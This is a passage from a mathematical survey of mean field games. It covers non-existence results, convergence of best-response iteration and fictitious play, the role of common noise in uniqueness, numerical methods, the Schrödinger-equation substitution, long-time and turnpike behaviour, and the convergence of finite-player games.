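In *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games*, Tembine, Zhu and Başar (2012) warned that a forward-backward system may have no solution. In the tracking example, this happens only at isolated horizons. In *Existence and non-existence for time-dependent mean field games with strong aggregation*, Cirant and Ghilli (2020) proved that it can happen at every horizon beyond some length if players are too strongly attracted to crowds.

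Suppose the population cost is −c·m(x)ᵃ, where m is the density of players and c and a are positive, so that the cost is lower where the crowd is denser. If the crowd squeezes into a region of width r in d dimensions, its density is of order 1/rᵈ, and each player gains about c/rᵃᵈ per unit of time. To stay inside the region despite the noise, a player has to keep steering at a speed of order 1/r, which costs about 1/r². If a·d > 2, the gain grows faster than the steering cost as r shrinks, and the crowd would benefit from collapsing to a point. If a·d = 2, the outcome depends on c. This borderline cost is −c·m² on a line and −c·m in a plane.

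For ad ≥ 2, Cirant and Ghilli define a number that compares the pull of the crowd with the spreading of the noise at the start:

e₀ = (c/(a + 1)) ∫ m₀ᵃ⁺¹ dx − ½ ∫ |∇m₀|²/m₀ dx.

(The noise strength is σ = √2 here, and all places are equally attractive apart from the crowd.) If e₀ is positive, they prove that the system has no classical solution once

T > d/(2e₀) + √(S₀/(2e₀)),

where S₀ = ∫|x|²m₀ dx is the initial spread of the crowd around the origin.

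The proof uses the spread S(t) = ∫|x|²m dx. A conservation law and an identity that comes from stretching space together give S″ ≥ 4e₀. The proof also assumes that the final cost never falls as one moves away from the origin, which implies S′(T) ≤ 2d. Integrating back from T gives S′(t) ≤ 2d − 4e₀(T − t). In a long game this bound is very negative at the start, so the spread would have to fall below zero before the end, which is impossible, and therefore there is no solution.

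For example, suppose people on a line start from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the cost is −33m². Then e₀ is about 0.51, and no solution exists for games longer than about 1.97. Solutions exist for short games, and Cirant and Ghilli prove that they exist for every T if c is small enough. For some values of c and T between these cases, it is not known from these theorems whether a solution exists.

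### Rounds of best responses that do not settle

As the tracking example with γ = −3 showed, a game may have exactly one equilibrium that players never reach by responding again and again to their last forecast. For the tracking example one can find the exact condition under which such rounds converge. A forecast error with the shape sin(πt/(2T)) keeps its shape, and each round multiplies it by

λ = γq / (q + π²/(4T²)).

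Faster-varying errors have smaller factors. Repeated best response therefore converges if |γ|q is below q + π²/(4T²) and diverges from almost any starting forecast if |γ|q is above it. When γ is between −1 and 1, it converges for every horizon. For q = 1 and γ = 2, it converges up to T = π/2, beyond the 1.32 that the contraction argument guarantees. For q = 1 and γ = −3, the limit is T ≈ 1.11, and at T = 2 each round multiplies the slowest-varying error by −1.86.

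Li, Fan and Ying (2020), in *A Simple Multiscale Method for Mean Field Games*, carried out the same analysis for general games on a grid. Close to the solution, one round multiplies the vector of errors by a matrix, and the rounds converge if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Their remedy is damping, which moves the forecast only a fraction a of the way toward the new crowd. In the tracking example, this changes the factor from λ to 1 − a + aλ. With a = ½, the factor −1.86 becomes −0.43, and the factors for all the other shapes lie between −0.43 and 0.5, so each round at least halves the error.

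Damping helps when the iteration overshoots, but not when each step pushes the crowd further in the same direction. For γ = 2 and T = 2, λ is 1.24, so the damped multiplier 1 − a + 1.24a is above 1 for every positive a.

In *fictitious play*, the players respond to the average of all the crowds computed so far. Delarue and Vasileiadis (2021), in *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games*, write the update as

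new average = (1/(n + 1)) × latest crowd + (n/(n + 1)) × old average.

The steps shrink as n grows, so there is no need to choose a. In the tracking example, round n multiplies each error by (n + λ)/(n + 1). For γ = −3, this removes the main error quickly, and what remains shrinks like 1/n, so a hundred rounds leave about 1% of it. For γ = 2 and T = 2, the error grows slowly, like n^0.24.

According to Delarue and Vasileiadis, most proofs that fictitious play converges concern monotone games or potential games, in which the equilibrium conditions come from a single minimisation. The tracking game has a potential for every γ. But for γ above 1, the part of the potential that depends on the mean is ½∫((z′)² − ω²z²) dt, which has no lower bound once ωT exceeds π/2. The equilibrium is then not a minimum, which explains why gradual improvement leads away from it.

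### Noise that restores uniqueness

Delarue and Ouknine (2024), in *Intrinsic regularization by noise for 1d mean field games*, remark that "uniqueness is rare" in mean field games. One can sometimes restore it by adding *common noise*, a random shock that hits all players at once, as a storm or a market crash does. The state equation becomes

dX = α dt + σ dW + ε dW⁰,

with the same W⁰ for everybody. The players' own noises average out over a large crowd, but the common noise does not. The crowd's path is now random, and an equilibrium has to specify a path for each possible course of the shocks.

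In one game of length 1, all players start at 0. Effort α costs ½α² per unit time, and the final cost is ½(x − c)², where x is the player's final position. The target c is four times the final mean, limited to between −1 and 1. Players who expect a target c steer toward it and bring the final mean to c/2. The game therefore has three equilibria, with targets 1, 0 and −1 and final means ½, 0 and −½. Each player's cost is 0.25 higher in the two outer equilibria than in the middle one.

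Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, analysed a very similar game in which players are also penalised for being away from zero before the end. This game also has three equilibria without common noise and exactly one with it, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches one of the outer two, each with probability one half, rather than the middle one, where players' penalties are lowest. The first small shock pushes the mean to one side, the expected target moves further in the same direction, and the crowd follows it. If the crowd starts away from zero, the limit is a single equilibrium.

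In the simplified game, the potential is −0.125 at the outer equilibria and 0 at the middle one, so the potential and the players' own costs are lowest at different equilibria. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games*, proved that for a class of such games, in any number of dimensions, letting the common noise vanish always leads to minimisers of the potential. For almost every starting mean there is only one minimiser.

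In these games the best speed is −Πx − s, where the offset s is the same for every player. In equilibrium, s is a function θ(t,z) of the time t and the current mean z. Without common noise, the equation for θ only carries its values along the paths of the mean. The graph of θ can then steepen and fold over, so that several offsets belong to the same mean. *Restoring uniqueness to mean-field games by randomizing the equilibria* (Delarue, 2018) compares this with Burgers' equation, a standard model of shock waves. Common noise helps because it adds the term (ε²/2)∂²θ/∂z², which smooths the graph before it can fold.

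It is essential here that the target is bounded. In the example it stays between −1 and 1, and Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom's theorem makes a similar assumption. Common noise doesn't help in the linear tracking example. After averaging over the shocks, the expected mean satisfies the same equation as before, z″ = −ω²z, with the same end conditions. That equation has no solution when ωT = π/2 and z₀ ≠ 0, so the game still has no equilibrium.

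A single common shock also moves everybody by the same amount, so it shifts the crowd without changing its shape. That is enough for uniqueness in games whose equilibria differ only in the mean, but Cirant's swaying crowds differ in shape. Delarue therefore used infinitely many independent noises, which push the distribution in every possible direction, and proved uniqueness for a class of games in which players have no noise of their own. In the version with finitely many players, each player has to interact with particular neighbours as well as with the whole crowd. This gives up a basic feature of mean field games, that only the distribution matters.

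Delarue and Ouknine kept that feature for states on a line. They list the crowd's members from left to right. The noise disturbs the list, and an extra force keeps it in order. Each player's equilibrium speed then depends only on the player's own state and the current distribution. The costs must be convex in the player's state but need not satisfy the Lasry-Lions condition. The method does not yet extend to states of more than one dimension, or to players who also have noise of their own.

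Common noise can also help with computation. Delarue and Vasileiadis proved that a modified fictitious play converges in linear-quadratic games with bounded couplings and common noise, even without a potential or monotone costs. They had no proof for the ordinary version. Their modification treats the common part of the players' steering as part of the shocks. A shock with a drift is equivalent to one without a drift if one reweights the probabilities of the outcomes, so each round can reweight the same set of random paths instead of computing new ones.

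### Solving all times at once

Since one cannot step both equations forward, Yves Achdou and Italo Capuzzo-Dolcetta proposed in 2010 to solve for all times together. Their method puts a grid over space and time, replaces derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points, and treats u and m at every point and time as unknowns in one large system of equations. With 100 positions and 100 moments there are 20,000 unknowns, and a second space dimension, also with 100 positions, raises this to two million. They discretise the two equations as mirror images, so that the terms that cancel in Lasry and Lions's uniqueness proof also cancel on the grid.

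Newton's method can solve the system by replacing the equations with a linear approximation around the current guess, solving that exactly, and repeating from the new guess. Each round solves for the forecast and the response together, which avoids overshooting. The equations for the mean in the tracking example are already linear, so one Newton round gives the exact answer for γ = −3 and T = 2, where repeated best response diverges. The method breaks down where the linear system has no unique solution, as at ωT = π/2. If a game has several equilibria, the starting guess determines which one Newton's method finds.

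Each round of Newton's method requires solving a very large linear system, and a poor starting guess may keep it from converging. Li and colleagues use Newton's method only on a very coarse grid, or replace it there with strongly damped best responses. They then interpolate the result to a finer grid, improve it with a few damped rounds, and continue to still finer grids. Another approach, continuation, solves an easier version of the game first and changes it step by step into the hard one. *Picard-Based Acceleration of Newton Continuation for Mean Field Game PDE Systems* (2026) speeds this up by mixing Picard steps, which are rounds of best response, into the Newton steps.

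Grids are infeasible when the state has many dimensions. With 100 points in each direction, a six-dimensional state needs 10¹² points for a single moment. Particle methods follow a sample of players instead. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines particles with flow matching, a technique from generative AI in which a neural network learns a velocity field that carries one distribution into another. The network turns the particles' sample paths into one velocity for each time and place, which links the description by individual paths with the description by densities. The method also handles games without a potential.

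For crowds in buildings, *A Monotone Meshfree-Particle Method for Mean Field Games on Scattered Point Clouds* (2026) solves the HJB equation on irregularly scattered points, which fit around walls more easily than a regular grid. Particles represent the crowd, bouncing off walls and disappearing at exits, and a fictitious-play loop connects them to the HJB solver. As in the exact equation, raising the costs never lowers the computed value function. But there is no proof that the loop converges to an equilibrium. The particle step is not the mirror image of the HJB scheme, so the method lacks the cancellation that makes Achdou and Capuzzo-Dolcetta's method work. The only exact solution available for testing the whole loop has a crowd that doesn't change over time. A linear-quadratic game with an explicit mean, such as the tracking example, would be a harder test.

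Tangpi and Touzi (2025), in *Particle system approximation of Nash equilibria in large games*, use particles to solve games that people play only once. Their particles follow "Langevin dynamics", but this is not the controlled Langevin equation of the players. It is the name of the algorithm. Each particle represents a possible choice x, and moves downhill on the cost F(x,m) while the computer adds random kicks:

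dX = −(∇F(X,m) + τ∇U(X)) dr + √(2τ) dW.

Here r is computing time, U is a bowl-shaped function that keeps the particles from wandering off, and m is the current distribution of the particles. The kicks, whose strength the user sets through the "temperature" τ, help particles escape hollows in the cost that are not its lowest point. The noise in the players' equation is part of the game, so the user cannot reduce it.

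For the cost ½(x − γz)², where z is the population mean and γ = −3, the only equilibrium has every player at 0. Repeated best response multiplies the mean by −3 each round, so a mean of 1 becomes −3, then 9, and so on. Under the Langevin algorithm with a small temperature τ, the mean shrinks roughly like exp(−4r) in running time r, because the particles take small steps and respond to each other's movements before they overshoot. As τ goes to zero, the particles gather at 0.

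Tangpi and Touzi prove convergence under either Lasry-Lions monotonicity or *displacement monotonicity*, which compares the slopes of the cost at two random states paired together. Unlike most earlier results of this type, theirs does not require weak interaction between the particles. For this cost, Lasry-Lions monotonicity requires γ ≤ 0, and displacement monotonicity requires γ ≤ 1. For γ = 2 both conditions fail, and the mean of the particles keeps moving away from zero, as the forecasts do in the long tracking game.

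## Quadratic costs and the link to the Schrödinger equation, 2009–2020

A numerical method gives the equilibrium of one game for one set of parameters, but it does not explain why the crowd moves as it does or what would happen if the noise were twice as strong. Physicists often get that kind of understanding from a model simple enough to analyse completely, such as the Ising model of a magnet, in which tiny magnets on a grid tend to line up with their neighbours. Bonnemain and colleagues wanted a mean field game that could serve the same purpose. Ullmo and colleagues note that few exactly solvable games were known, and that most of these were in a steady state. Both groups chose games with the control cost ½|α|², because a change of variables makes the equations of these games resemble a well-studied equation from quantum physics.

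### Two diffusion equations

With this control cost, the HJB equation contains the term ½|∇u|², which makes it nonlinear even when the crowd has no influence. Olivier Guéant, Lasry and Lions introduced a substitution that removes the term. Define two new functions, Φ and Γ, by

Φ = exp(−u/σ²) and m = ΓΦ.

Then u = −σ² ln Φ, and its derivatives are

∂ₜu = −σ² ∂ₜΦ/Φ, ∇u = −σ² ∇Φ/Φ, Δu = −σ² ΔΦ/Φ + σ² |∇Φ|²/Φ².

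In the HJB equation, the noise term −(σ²/2)Δu now contributes −(σ⁴/2)|∇Φ|²/Φ², and ½|∇u|² contributes the same quantity with a plus sign. The two cancel, which leaves

−∂ₜΦ = (σ²/2)ΔΦ − (F/σ²)Φ, with Φ = exp(−G/σ²) at time T.

In the Fokker-Planck equation, m∇u becomes −σ²Γ∇Φ, and the equation simplifies to ∂ₜ(ΓΦ) = (σ²/2)(ΦΔΓ − ΓΔΦ). Substituting the equation for ∂ₜΦ gives

∂ₜΓ = (σ²/2)ΔΓ − (F/σ²)Γ, with Γ = m₀/Φ at time 0.

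The two equations are now the same except for the direction of time. Both functions spread like heat and shrink at the rate F/σ², which is larger where the population cost F is higher. Φ is large where the expected future cost is low, and the best velocity, σ²∇Φ/Φ, points toward larger Φ.

The players in the first example, who only wanted to finish near zero, had F = 0 and G = ½x². For them, Φ at time T is exp(−x²/(2σ²)), a bell curve with variance σ². Solving the heat equation backward from T to t increases the variance to σ²(1 + T − t) and multiplies the peak by 1/√(1 + T − t). Taking −σ² times the logarithm of this curve gives the value function found earlier, x²/(2(1 + T − t)) + (σ²/2)·ln(1 + T − t).

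The substitution works only if the control cost is quadratic and the noise is equally strong in every direction, since otherwise the two squared terms do not cancel. Each equation still contains the other's unknown, because F depends on m = ΓΦ. The equations also still have data at both ends of the time interval, because Γ starts from m₀/Φ(0), and Φ(0) is known only after solving for Φ backward from time T.

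Guéant (2011), in *Mean field games equations with quadratic Hamiltonian*, used the new form to solve the equations iteratively. The method starts with Γ = 0, which means no players, and solves for Φ. It then uses that Φ to solve for Γ, and continues alternating between the two. If F is bounded and rises with the density at the player's own position, Φ decreases and Γ increases from round to round, and they converge to a solution. Repeated best responses can overshoot in games where players avoid one another, but here each function approaches its limit from one side. The intermediate densities do not describe possible populations, because each has the right total mass at time 0 but loses some during the game. Mass stays constant only in the limit.

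### The same equation in imaginary time

The Schrödinger equation describes a quantum particle by a wave ψ(t,x), whose squared size |ψ|² is the probability density of finding the particle at x. For a particle of mass 1 in a potential F, it is

iħ ∂ₜψ = −(ħ²/2)Δψ + Fψ,

where i is the square root of −1 and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Replace ħ by σ² and t by −it, and the result is the equation for Γ. Replacing t by +it gives the equation for Φ. When F depends on the density |ψ|², the equation is the *nonlinear Schrödinger equation*, which physicists have used for decades to describe very cold gases, light in certain materials and waves in fluids. Swiecicki, Gobron and Ullmo (2015), in *An [imaginary time] Schrödinger approach to mean field games*, pointed out the correspondence and began to transfer methods from that field.

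The correspondence is formal. The wave ψ takes complex values and the density is ψ times its complex conjugate, so waves can cancel each other out, whereas Φ and Γ are positive real functions whose product is the density. Knowing ψ at one moment is also enough to compute it at every later moment, which is impossible in the game.

Still, some standard results carry over. Suppose that F = U(x) + f(m(x)), so that players care about the place and about the density where they stand. The mean position X of the crowd then satisfies

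X″ = average of ∇U over the crowd.

The function f drops out because the integral of m∇f(m) over all space is zero, so the interaction's effects on players on opposite sides of the crowd cancel. The crowd accelerates toward places with a higher cost because players move fast at first and slow down as they approach a low-cost place. Their acceleration therefore points away from it.

A second result is a conserved quantity. Noise carries players from dense places to thin ones, so the net velocity at which the density flows is v = −∇u − (σ²/2)∇m/m. For F = U + c·m, the *energy*

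E = ½∫|v|²m dx − (σ⁴/8)∫|∇m|²/m dx − ∫(Um + ½cm²) dx

stays the same throughout the game. Like the conserved quantity in the tracking example, one can't compute it without solving the game. In a long game, however, the population's behaviour in the middle supplies it.

### Long games settle down

Consider first a game in which F depends only on position. The equations for Φ and Γ are then linear, and Ullmo and colleagues solve them by expanding in the eigenfunctions ψ₀, ψ₁, … of the operator −(σ⁴/2)Δ + F. These are shapes that the equations only rescale. The part of Φ with shape ψₖ shrinks by the factor exp(−λₖs/σ²) over a time s, where λₖ is its eigenvalue. After a long enough time, the shape with the lowest eigenvalue, λ₀, outweighs all the others. This happens to Φ going backward from T and to Γ going forward from 0. In the middle of a long game both are therefore proportional to ψ₀, and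 the density is

m = ψ₀².

The time it takes to approach this state is σ²/(λ₁ − λ₀). For F = ½qx², this time is 1/√q, regardless of the noise, and ψ₀² is a normal density with variance σ²/(2√q).

This is the steady density of Lasry and Lions's never-ending games, and mathematicians and physicists call it the *ergodic state*. When F does depend on the crowd, the density m̄ = ψ² of the ergodic state solves

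λψ = −(σ⁴/2)Δψ + F(x,ψ²)ψ,

where λ is a player's average cost per unit of time.

The main theorem about long games with such crowd effects comes from Cardaliaguet, Lasry, Lions and Porretta. Their first paper, *Long time average of mean field games*, showed that the solution approaches the ergodic state at an exponential rate. Cardaliaguet, Lasry and colleagues (2013), in *Long time average of mean field games with a nonlocal coupling*, proved the same for costs that depend on the whole distribution. The conditions are as follows:

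- the players move in a box whose opposite sides are joined, with noise in every direction;
- the control cost is ½|α|²;
- F and G satisfy Lasry-Lions monotonicity;
- F and G smooth the distribution, so that they vary gently with position even if the crowd is uneven.

There are then positive constants C and ω, the same for every horizon T, such that

‖m(t) − m̄‖ + ‖∇u(t) − ∇ū‖ ≤ C(e^(−ωt) + e^(−ω(T−t))).

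Here ū is the value function of the ergodic state, and the double bars measure the largest difference between two functions and between their first two derivatives. The first exponential is the effect of the starting distribution, which fades as the game goes on, and the second is the effect of the final cost, which grows as the end approaches.

The tracking game with q = 1 and γ = ½ shows the same pattern, although its state space is unbounded and it isn't monotone. Let the mean start at 1, and add the final cost ½(x − 1)². In a long game the mean is very nearly

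z(t) = e^(−kt) + 0.59·e^(−k(T−t)), with k ≈ 0.71.

The crowd's mean position moves close to 0, stays there, and at the end moves out to 0.59, a compromise between the final target and the cost of reaching it. It is more than 0.01 from 0 for about the first 6.5 and the last 5.8 units of time, whatever the game's length T. It therefore stays within 0.01 of 0 for 7.7 units of time when T = 20 and 188 when T = 200.

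We can then split a long game into two simpler ones. The opening game starts from the initial density m₀ and uses the ergodic value function as its final cost, so it doesn't depend on the original final cost G. The closing game keeps G but starts from the ergodic density, whatever m₀ was.

Control theorists call this the *turnpike property*, because a driver on a long journey joins the motorway early and leaves it near the destination. Porretta's *On the turnpike property for mean field games* (2018) proved it for monotone games with other control costs, provided that the best speed has an upper limit and the Hamiltonian is locally uniformly convex. The ergodic state is unstable. In the tracking game, z″ = k²z has one solution that decays to zero and one that grows, so a crowd with a slightly wrong initial speed would drift away. The players stay near zero for a long time because their forecast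 extends to the end of the game.

Without monotonicity, the population may never settle. With γ = 2 the mean follows a cosine, and in Cirant's models, where players prefer to be near one another, the population can oscillate for the whole game. Cardaliaguet (2013), in *Long time average of first order mean field games and weak KAM theory*, described the earlier exponential rate as holding when the coupling and the noise are "strong enough", and then studied games with no noise. In those games the ergodic state need not be unique. If F = 0, for example, any distribution of players who stand still is an equilibrium. Under an extra condition the average cost λ is still unique, but much less is known about where the players go.

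Even with noise, the long-run limit of the value function took longer to establish. *Long time behavior of the master equation in mean-field game theory* (Cardaliaguet and Porretta, 2017) proved, for general Hamiltonians, that the value function minus the accumulated cost λ(T − t) converges as the game gets longer. At time 0, however, the limit usually depends on the starting distribution, so it is not simply ū. In a very long tracking game, for example, the best speed at time 0 is −x + 0.29z₀, while in the ergodic state it is −x, because the crowd hasn't yet settled at the start, however long the game is.

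### A crowd held together by attraction

Now let players on a line like company and have no preferred place, so that F = −g·m(x) with g positive. The equation for the ergodic state is

λψ = −(σ⁴/2)ψ″ − gψ³.

Try ψ = A/cosh(x/η). Its second derivative is ψ/η² − 2ψ³/(A²η²). Matching the terms in ψ gives λ = −σ⁴/(2η²), and matching the terms in ψ³ gives gA² = σ⁴/η². The density must also integrate to 1, which requires A² = 1/(2η). Together these give

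m(x) = sech²(x/η)/(2η), with η = 2σ⁴/g and λ = −g²/(8σ⁴),

where sech is 1/cosh. With σ = 1 and g = 4, the width η is 0.5 and the density at the centre is 1. About 76% of the players are within 0.5 of the centre. Doubling the attraction halves the width, and doubling the noise makes the crowd 16 times as wide.

A player at x steers with velocity −(σ²/η)·tanh(x/η), here −2·tanh(2x). Players near the centre hardly steer, while those farther out head back at a speed of nearly 2. Per unit of time, the average steering cost is 0.67 and the average gain from company is 2.67, so the average total cost is λ = −2. All players would do better in a tighter crowd. A planner, who would also count the company that each player gives to the others, would choose the same shape with half the width, lowering the average cost to −2.67.

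Physicists call this shape a *soliton*, a lump that keeps its form as it travels. If no place on the line is better than another, the lump can be centred anywhere, so there are infinitely many ergodic states. Ullmo and colleagues find that if some places are slightly better than others, the lump is centred close to the best one. For the cost −g·mᵃ, the lump's width is proportional to (σ⁴/g)^(1/(2−a)). This formula breaks down at a = 2, and above that value Cirant and Ghilli's crowds collapse.

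Monotonicity fails for this cost, so the theorem on long games does not apply. Swiecicki and colleagues instead used approximations to work out how the game evolves over time. In their numerical example, F = −2m + (π²/8)(x − 0.5)², σ is 0.45 and the game lasts 4 units of time. The crowd starts around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the final cost, 2π²(x − 0.8)², draws it toward 0.8.

The soliton for these numbers has η ≈ 0.04. If one approximates the crowd by a normal density whose standard deviation is q times its ergodic value, then q + ln|q − 1| falls at a constant rate. The crowd contracts to within 10% of its ergodic width in about 0.1 units of time, while its centre X barely moves. The crowd then moves like a single particle of mass 1, with X″ = (π²/4)(X − 0.5). X approaches 0.5, is still within 0.01 of it at half-time, and then accelerates to end near 0.79. Near the end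 the crowd spreads out a little, because steering against the noise is no longer worthwhile. Swiecicki and colleagues found that this description agrees very well with a numerical solution of the full equations.

The attraction between players is the strongest influence in this game, but it mainly affects how tight the crowd is. The crowd's path depends almost entirely on the costs of the various places, because the interaction cancels in the equation for the crowd's mean position.

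If the cost of being in each place has several low points, several paths may satisfy the conditions at both ends. Swiecicki and colleagues suggest choosing the path with the lowest cost. The crowd's resting place would then change abruptly as the horizon grows. But the higher-cost paths are equilibria too, so this choice is reasonable only if something else, such as an agreement among the players, leads them to the lowest-cost path.

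### A crowd that spreads out

Bonnemain and colleagues studied the opposite case, F = c·m + U with c positive, in which players avoid each other and the cost is monotone. They started with nearly all players at the point where U is lowest, so that the crowd would pass through several regimes on its way to the ergodic state.

The length ℓ = σ⁴/c separates the first two regimes. While the crowd is much narrower than ℓ, noise dominates. The density is close to a normal curve with standard deviation σ√t, as if nobody were steering. Once the crowd is much wider than ℓ, avoidance dominates and the density takes the form of an upside-down parabola,

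m(t,x) = 3(z² − x²)/(4z³) for |x| < z,

whose half-width z(t) satisfies z″ = −3c/(2z²). A stone thrown straight up from a planet without air obeys an equation of the same form. At first z grows like t^(2/3), faster than the √t of the noisy regime, and later it slows down.

In the third regime the crowd is so wide that the differences between places matter, and it comes to rest. Where there are players, the density is approximately

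m̄(x) = (λ − U(x))/c,

so that U + c·m̄ equals λ everywhere in the crowd. This is the equilibrium condition of a game that people play only once. The approximation ignores the noise, and so the density drops to zero at a sharp edge. In reality noise pushes some players beyond the edge, and Bonnemain and colleagues describe these thin tails with a separate formula.

Each regime has a simple solution, and one uses the energy to join them. The players' initial speeds determine how far the crowd spreads, as a stone's launch speed determines how high it goes, except that the players choose their speeds to suit the end of the game. Suppose that U = 0, c = 2 and there is no final cost. If noise is negligible, a crowd that starts at a point spreads until z′ = 0 at time T. Its final half-width is (2√(3c)·T/π)^(2/3), and its energy is −3c/10 divided by that half-width. For T = 20 the half-width is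 9.9 and the energy is −0.061. For T = 40 they are 15.7 and −0.038.

When noise matters at the start, Bonnemain and colleagues require the normal curve and the parabola to have the same energy and to reach the width ℓ at the same time. These two conditions fix both unknowns. For σ = 1.2, c = 2, an initial width of 0.2 and T = 300, they obtain E = −0.00995, and the widths they predict from this agree well with a numerical solution.

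In a long game with a landscape, the ergodic state determines the energy, because v is zero there. For U = 0.1x², σ = 0.4 and c = 2, the resting crowd has a half-width of about 2.5 and an energy of about −0.36. One can then work back to the opening and estimate that the crowd comes to rest after about 2.5 units of time, in a game that lasts 15. Bonnemain and colleagues present the time estimate as qualitative, since it ignores the landscape until the crowd has almost stopped. Their analysis also covers only one dimension and strong avoidance. Within those limits, it solves the problem of having data at both ends of the game by replacing the data at the distant end with the ergodic state, which one can compute first.

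### Players with momentum

So far players have chosen their velocity, so they can reverse direction in an instant. A car or a running person cannot. Camilli (2020), in *A quadratic Mean Field Games model for the Langevin equation*, gives each player a position X and a velocity V, with

dX = V dt and dV = −b(X) dt + α dt + σ dW.

The player now controls the acceleration α, still at a cost of ½|α|², while b is a force that depends on position and noise disturbs only the velocity. Without noise or other players, someone who has to walk 100 metres in 100 seconds, starting and finishing at rest, speeds up to 1.5 metres a second at the halfway point and then slows down. In the earlier model, where the cost applied to velocity, the same person would walk at a steady 1 metre a second.

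The value function u(t,x,v) and the density m(t,x,v) depend on both position and velocity, and the best acceleration is minus the slope of u in the direction of velocity. The substitution Φ = exp(−u/σ²), m = ΓΦ works as before, because the noise and the squared term both involve only derivatives in v. It gives

−∂ₜΦ = (σ²/2)ΔᵥΦ + v·∇ₓΦ − b·∇ᵥΦ − (F/σ²)Φ,

∂ₜΓ = (σ²/2)ΔᵥΓ − v·∇ₓΓ + b·∇ᵥΓ − (F/σ²)Γ.

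The new terms move players at their current velocity and change that velocity through b. The difficulty is that noise acts directly only on velocity, so it smooths the solution in x only indirectly, by making position uncertain. Camilli combines existing theory for such equations with Guéant's alternating scheme to prove that a solution exists. The proof assumes that F is bounded and strictly increasing in the density, and that players' initial speeds are bounded.

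F depends on the density of players at the same position and velocity, so two people who meet while walking in opposite directions do not count as crowding each other. A model of a busy corridor would need a cost that depends on everyone at the same position, whatever their velocity, and the theorem does not cover such costs.

### Players in a landscape

If friction is strong, a particle with momentum loses it almost at once, and only its position matters. Its equation then has the form

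dX = −∇h(X) dt + α dt + σ dW,

where h is the height of a landscape. Without steering, players drift downhill, and effort is needed only to do something else. Unlike a population cost U, which gives players a reason to move, h moves them itself. Bakshi, Grover and Theodorou (2019), in *On Mean Field Games for Agents with Langevin Dynamics*, studied the ergodic states of such games, with the control cost ½R|α|² and a rate ρ at which players discount future costs. If ū is the value function of the ergodic state, the density is

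m̄ = exp(−(2/σ²)(h + ū/R))/Z,

where Z makes the total equal to 1. Players thus behave like particles in a modified landscape, h + ū/R, that includes their own steering.

Bakshi and colleagues asked whether the population returns to this state after a small disturbance, when everyone responds optimally to the forecast of the return. For a single player who follows the ergodic rule, a disturbance is a sum of patterns that each fade at their own rate, r₁ < r₂ < …. These rates are real numbers because the steady motion is reversible, meaning that it is statistically the same when run backward in time. The same patterns separate the linearised mean field game system into pairs of equations, and each pair can be solved on its own.

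For the cost F = −ln m, under which players like company, the condition for stability is

r₁ > 2/(σ²R) − ρ.

The slowest-fading pattern must fade faster than the attraction can reinforce it. Without discounting, a pattern that violates this condition oscillates without growing or fading, as the crowds do in Cirant's work.

One can check the condition by hand in a flat landscape with σ = R = 1, no discounting and F = ½qx² − ln m. The ergodic density is normal and r₁ = 1 + √(1 + q), so the condition r₁ > 2 holds for every positive q. With q = 3, a single player's displacement fades at the rate 3, but a displacement of the whole crowd fades only at the rate √3 ≈ 1.73, because the −ln m term rewards players for staying near others and so slows their return to the origin. With q = 0, players have no preferred location apart from being near others, and a displaced crowd stays where it is.

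Stability is harder to achieve in a landscape with two deep valleys. Players rarely cross the ridge between them, so r₁ is close to zero, and stability requires a high cost of effort, strong noise or heavy discounting. Bakshi and colleagues simulated 500 players in a landscape with valleys at −1 and 1, where the players wanted to be at 1 and near others. They chose ρ = 5 and 2/(σ²R) = 4, so the stability condition held however slowly players crossed. Some players began in the left valley and were stuck there for a while, but the population eventually gathered around 1.

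In that simulation the players used the ergodic rule from the start, ignoring the temporary state of the crowd. Small disturbances then fade at the rate r₁ or faster, whatever F is, because the players do not react to one another. This makes the rule easy to implement, but it is not an equilibrium while the crowd settles, since a player who foresaw the crowd's return could do slightly better. In a second simulation the players only wanted to be close to the population mean, and effort was heavily penalized. Most of them moved to the right valley, but the noise carried some the other way, and the population never reached agreement.

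## Whether finite games converge to the limit, 2013–2026

Solitons and spreading parabolas describe games with infinitely many players, but every real game has a finite number. Huang, Caines and Malhamé's ε-Nash theorem covers large finite games whose players use the strategies of the limit. Players in an exact equilibrium of the finite game may use different strategies. The *convergence problem* is whether these exact equilibria approach a mean field equilibrium as the number of players N grows.

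In 2006, Lasry and Lions answered the convergence question for long-run games in which players look only at their own position. Fischer (2014), in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, still found few rigorous results, most of them for long-run games with a special structure.

### What players can react to

The difficulty of proving convergence depends on what the players can see. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, a player's speed may depend on the random shocks so far but not on where the other players are. If one player deviates, the shocks stay the same, so nobody else changes speed. In a *closed-loop* equilibrium, a player's speed may depend on the current positions of all players, and sometimes on their past positions too. A deviation changes those positions, so the other players may react.

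In the tracking example the reaction is mild. Let each player's target be γ times the average of the others, with q = 1 and γ = ½. Far from the end of a long game, the mean returns to zero at the rate 0.7071 for every N if players use open-loop strategies. With full-state rules it returns more slowly, at the rate 0.679 for two players, 0.704 for 11 and 0.7067 for 101. A player who stays far from zero draws the others outward, which moves the player's own target closer and slightly reduces the penalty for staying there. But each of the others responds to that player with a strength proportional to 1/(N − 1), so the effect fades as N grows.

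Other full-state rules react much more strongly to a single player's move. If everyone follows the rule "run left as soon as anybody crosses this line", one player's step can move the whole crowd, however large it is. A convergence proof for closed-loop games has to show that such rules cannot sustain an equilibrium that the mean field game lacks.

### Open-loop games and random crowds

Fischer studied open-loop games over a finite period. For each number of players N, he took the empirical distribution of the players' paths, controls and noises. Under a mild condition on the size of the controls and starting states, these distributions stay in a compact set, so some subsequence converges. In the limit, a typical player moves according to the state equation of the mean field game.

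To show that the limiting strategy is optimal, suppose that another strategy would lower the cost by some amount δ. If one player in each finite game switches to it and the others don't change their strategies, the crowd changes by only about 1/N, so for large N the player gains nearly δ. This contradicts the assumption that the players were in equilibrium. The argument also covers approximate equilibria and games without noise. *On the asymptotic nature of first order mean field games* (Fischer and Silva, 2019) later gave a shorter proof for games without noise.

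Fischer had to assume that the limiting crowd follows a nonrandom path. He could verify this when the players' strategies are independent and have the same distribution. In general the assumption may fail, even though each player's noise is independent of the others'.

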